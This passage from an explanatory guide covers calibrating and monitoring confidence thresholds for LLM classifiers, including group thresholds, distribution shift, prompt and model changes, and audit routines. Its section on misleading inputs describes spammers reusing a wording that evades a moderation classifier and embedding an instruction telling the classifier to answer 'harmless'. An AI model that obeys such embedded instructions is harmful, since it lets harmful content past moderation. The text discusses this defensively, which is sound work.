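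The researchers' full method also divides the allowed 5% among all the groups, so that every limit holds at once. On the original mix, this reduced coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. The method also needs more labels. It leaves out any group with fewer than 30 labelled items, but even 30 may be too few, because when the 5% is divided among five groups, each group needs at least 44 accepted items, all correct, to certify a 10% limit.

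Much of the benefit came from accepting fewer answers. When Salem and colleagues made a single threshold strict enough to match the full method's coverage, it controlled the worst group's error rate about as well in five of six comparisons. This may not hold for groups such as languages. Salem and colleagues defined their groups by the score itself, so a stricter threshold automatically removed the hard questions. In the invented example, Portuguese items at 0.95 are wrong much more often than English items with the same score, and a single threshold can't separate them.

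A team should choose its groups before it sees the errors and include only those it can identify when an item arrives. For each group, it should report the number of accepted items, coverage, selective risk and the upper confidence bound. If a group has too few items for a useful bound, it can share a threshold with a broader group, or its items can go to the second stage. A group with a stricter threshold will also wait longer for decisions, and coverage by group shows which groups are affected.

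### New kinds of input

New inputs can differ from the data used to set the threshold in more than their proportions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, a preprint by Varun Kotte, tested thresholds set on one dataset and used on another. Two kinds of transfer involved finding names in text, going from news to social media or to Wikipedia. The third went from trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. Across models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, a fixed threshold broke a 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. In the other two, the policy accepted almost nothing.

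These cases were very hard, with the models wrong on 40% to 84% of the new data. By the formula for the minimum share a team must escalate, even a team with a perfect confidence score would have had to escalate 33% to 82% of the items. The tasks were also extraction and question answering, where an output can be partly or wholly wrong in many ways. The results are a strong reason to check accuracy before reusing a threshold, but they don't show how often a threshold fails when a classifier is still accurate on the new inputs.

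Milder changes also caused failures. Kotte kept the data in its original order, such as by publication date, and set thresholds on the earlier part. On the later part, 15 of 25 settings broke the limit.

The preprint also tested a rule that adjusts the threshold as errors come in. This rule also broke the limit in 14 of the 16 transfers, but that is weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general, because the rule as printed *lowers* the threshold when errors are too common, which lets more of them through. In half of the transfers, it accepted about 90% or more of the outputs.

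A transferred threshold can also be too strict. Salem and colleagues moved thresholds from a harder set of exam questions to the science questions. Llama 3.1 8B then answered only 28.8% of the science questions, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was set on science questions, and the other two models answered none. Labelling more science questions solved the problem. With 25 labels, Llama's threshold could not pass the test, but with 50 it accepted 27.7% of the questions, with 100 it accepted 55.9%, and with 500 it accepted 70.4%. A team entering a new market or adding a new source should therefore expect to escalate everything from it until a few hundred items have labels.

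### A new model version or an edited prompt

A team can change its own inputs to the model without realising that it has invalidated the threshold. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt and then used it with two others:

| Prompt | Error rate, old threshold | Coverage, old threshold | Error rate, new threshold | Coverage, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
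| More formal wording | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

Formal wording made little difference, but asking for reasoning raised the error rate to twice the 10% limit. Setting a new threshold fixed this but cut the remaining coverage by nearly half. A team should test every prompt edit, however harmless or helpful it looks, because someone who reads only the three prompts might well expect the reasoning prompt to be the safest.

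A new model needs a new threshold too, as the satellite-image study described earlier showed. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can also change its scores. When Salem and colleagues stored the weights of Gemma 3 4B with 4 bits instead of 16, accuracy fell by less than four points. They set a new threshold for the compressed model, which kept the error rate within the 10% limit, but coverage fell from 29.4% to 5.8%.

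A confidence score that a team trains itself can also become less reliable when conditions change. Gulati and Wunder trained small classifiers on the internal activations of three open-weight models to detect wrong answers to maths problems. When they moved a classifier to a different set of problems, its AUROC was lower than that of a classifier trained on the new set. This was true for every model and in both directions. The precision of the model weights and the maximum answer length changed at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which change lowered the AUROC. They advise validating a score again after any change to the model, the data or the way answers are generated.

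If a provider offers dated model versions, a team should request one by name, because a general model name may later point to a newer version. The team should also record the dated version's retirement date and schedule the next test for before then.

### Inputs written to mislead the classifier

The error guarantee assumes that future inputs resemble a random sample of past ones. Someone who wants a harmful message accepted can break this assumption by trying many wordings and reusing one that works. In the moderation example, if a spammer finds a wording that scores above the threshold as harmless and sends it 500 times, errors among accepted messages rise from 27 to 527, and the error rate rises from 0.3% to 5.5%. The sender can also put an instruction to the classifier in the message, such as to answer "harmless" with full confidence.

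Examples drawn from ordinary traffic to choose a threshold don't cover attacks that use deliberately misleading inputs. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* excludes these attacks from its guarantee, and Gulati and Wunder also limit their claims to settings without an adversary. A team that expects attacks should test the classifier on such inputs and report the results separately, since the proportion of attacks in future traffic is unknown. The team can also group near-identical messages and send one from each large group to a reviewer, whatever its score.

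### Why reviewing escalated items is not enough

Reviewers who correct escalated items produce a steady supply of labels, but a team can't use these labels alone to monitor the whole policy, because high-confidence errors are never escalated. In the invented example, reviewers see 600 items with 98 errors. If errors among the 1,400 accepted items doubled from 58 to 116, the review queue could look exactly the same.

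*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a case of this blind spot. Four screening workflows had all passed over 209 of 1,131 records, so nobody retrieved the full texts. A later run with GPT-5.4 selected 13 of the 209. The researchers reread the titles and abstracts of those 13 and decided that two should have gone forward. They found these two only because a different system selected them. The eligibility of the other 196 records remains unverified.

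*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked machine translations from Pali by risk and checked 3,000 passages across the whole range. This sample showed that reviewing the riskiest 20% of the full collection would catch only about 40% of the major errors. Reviewers who saw only the 500 riskiest passages, 28.0% of which had a major error, might have thought the ranking worked very well, and they could not have estimated how many errors it missed. A panel of language models judged the errors, so the exact figures are uncertain.

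### A monitoring routine

A team can watch for the failures described above with four regular tasks.

1. *Log every decision.* For each item, the team records the label, the unrounded score, the threshold, the model version, the prompt version and whether it accepted the label. It also records the language, source and length, so that it can analyse groups later.

2. *Compare the scores with those in the test set.* This needs no labels, so the team can do it every day or week. In the invented example, 70% of test items scored 0.95 or higher. If a week also brings 2,000 independent items, chance alone should rarely move this share by more than three points. A larger change in either direction calls for an investigation. In the test by Salem and colleagues, the reasoning prompt lowered coverage from 87% to 67%, so this check would have caught it.

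3. *Audit a random sample of accepted items.* Scores can stay the same while accuracy falls, for example when a new slang term is as familiar to the model as the old one but means something different. Only labels can reveal that. The reviewer should not see the classifier's label first.

4. *Retest after every change.* The team runs the old and new versions on the same labelled items, checks the results by class and by group, and sets a new threshold on separate data. Until the new version passes, the old one stays in use. If the old version is no longer available, everything goes to the second stage.

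The audit should be large enough to detect the change that matters. Suppose the team in the invented example labels 200 accepted items a week and raises an alarm if 14 or more are wrong. If selective risk stays at its original 4.1%, there would be a false alarm about one week in 25. If the risk doubled, the team would have about a 78% chance of raising the alarm in any given week, so a persistent problem would rarely go unnoticed for more than two weeks.

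For a rare class, the same audit would be far too small, since 200 accepted messages with a 0.3% error rate contain less than one harmful message on average. The team needs a separate sample weighted towards accepted messages that are more likely to be harmful, such as those with lower scores or from newly created accounts. User complaints can uncover more cases, but they are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

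Even a good audit finds errors only after the policy has accepted them. Kotte proves that if a procedure receives the true outcome only for the items it accepts, and it accepts any items, some change in the inputs can make it exceed its limit. The team should therefore decide in advance what an alarm will trigger, such as a stricter threshold for one group or a temporary return to full review. Each month, it should also add a small random sample of all incoming items, including those it escalates, to its labelled data, so that a recent test set is ready for the next change.
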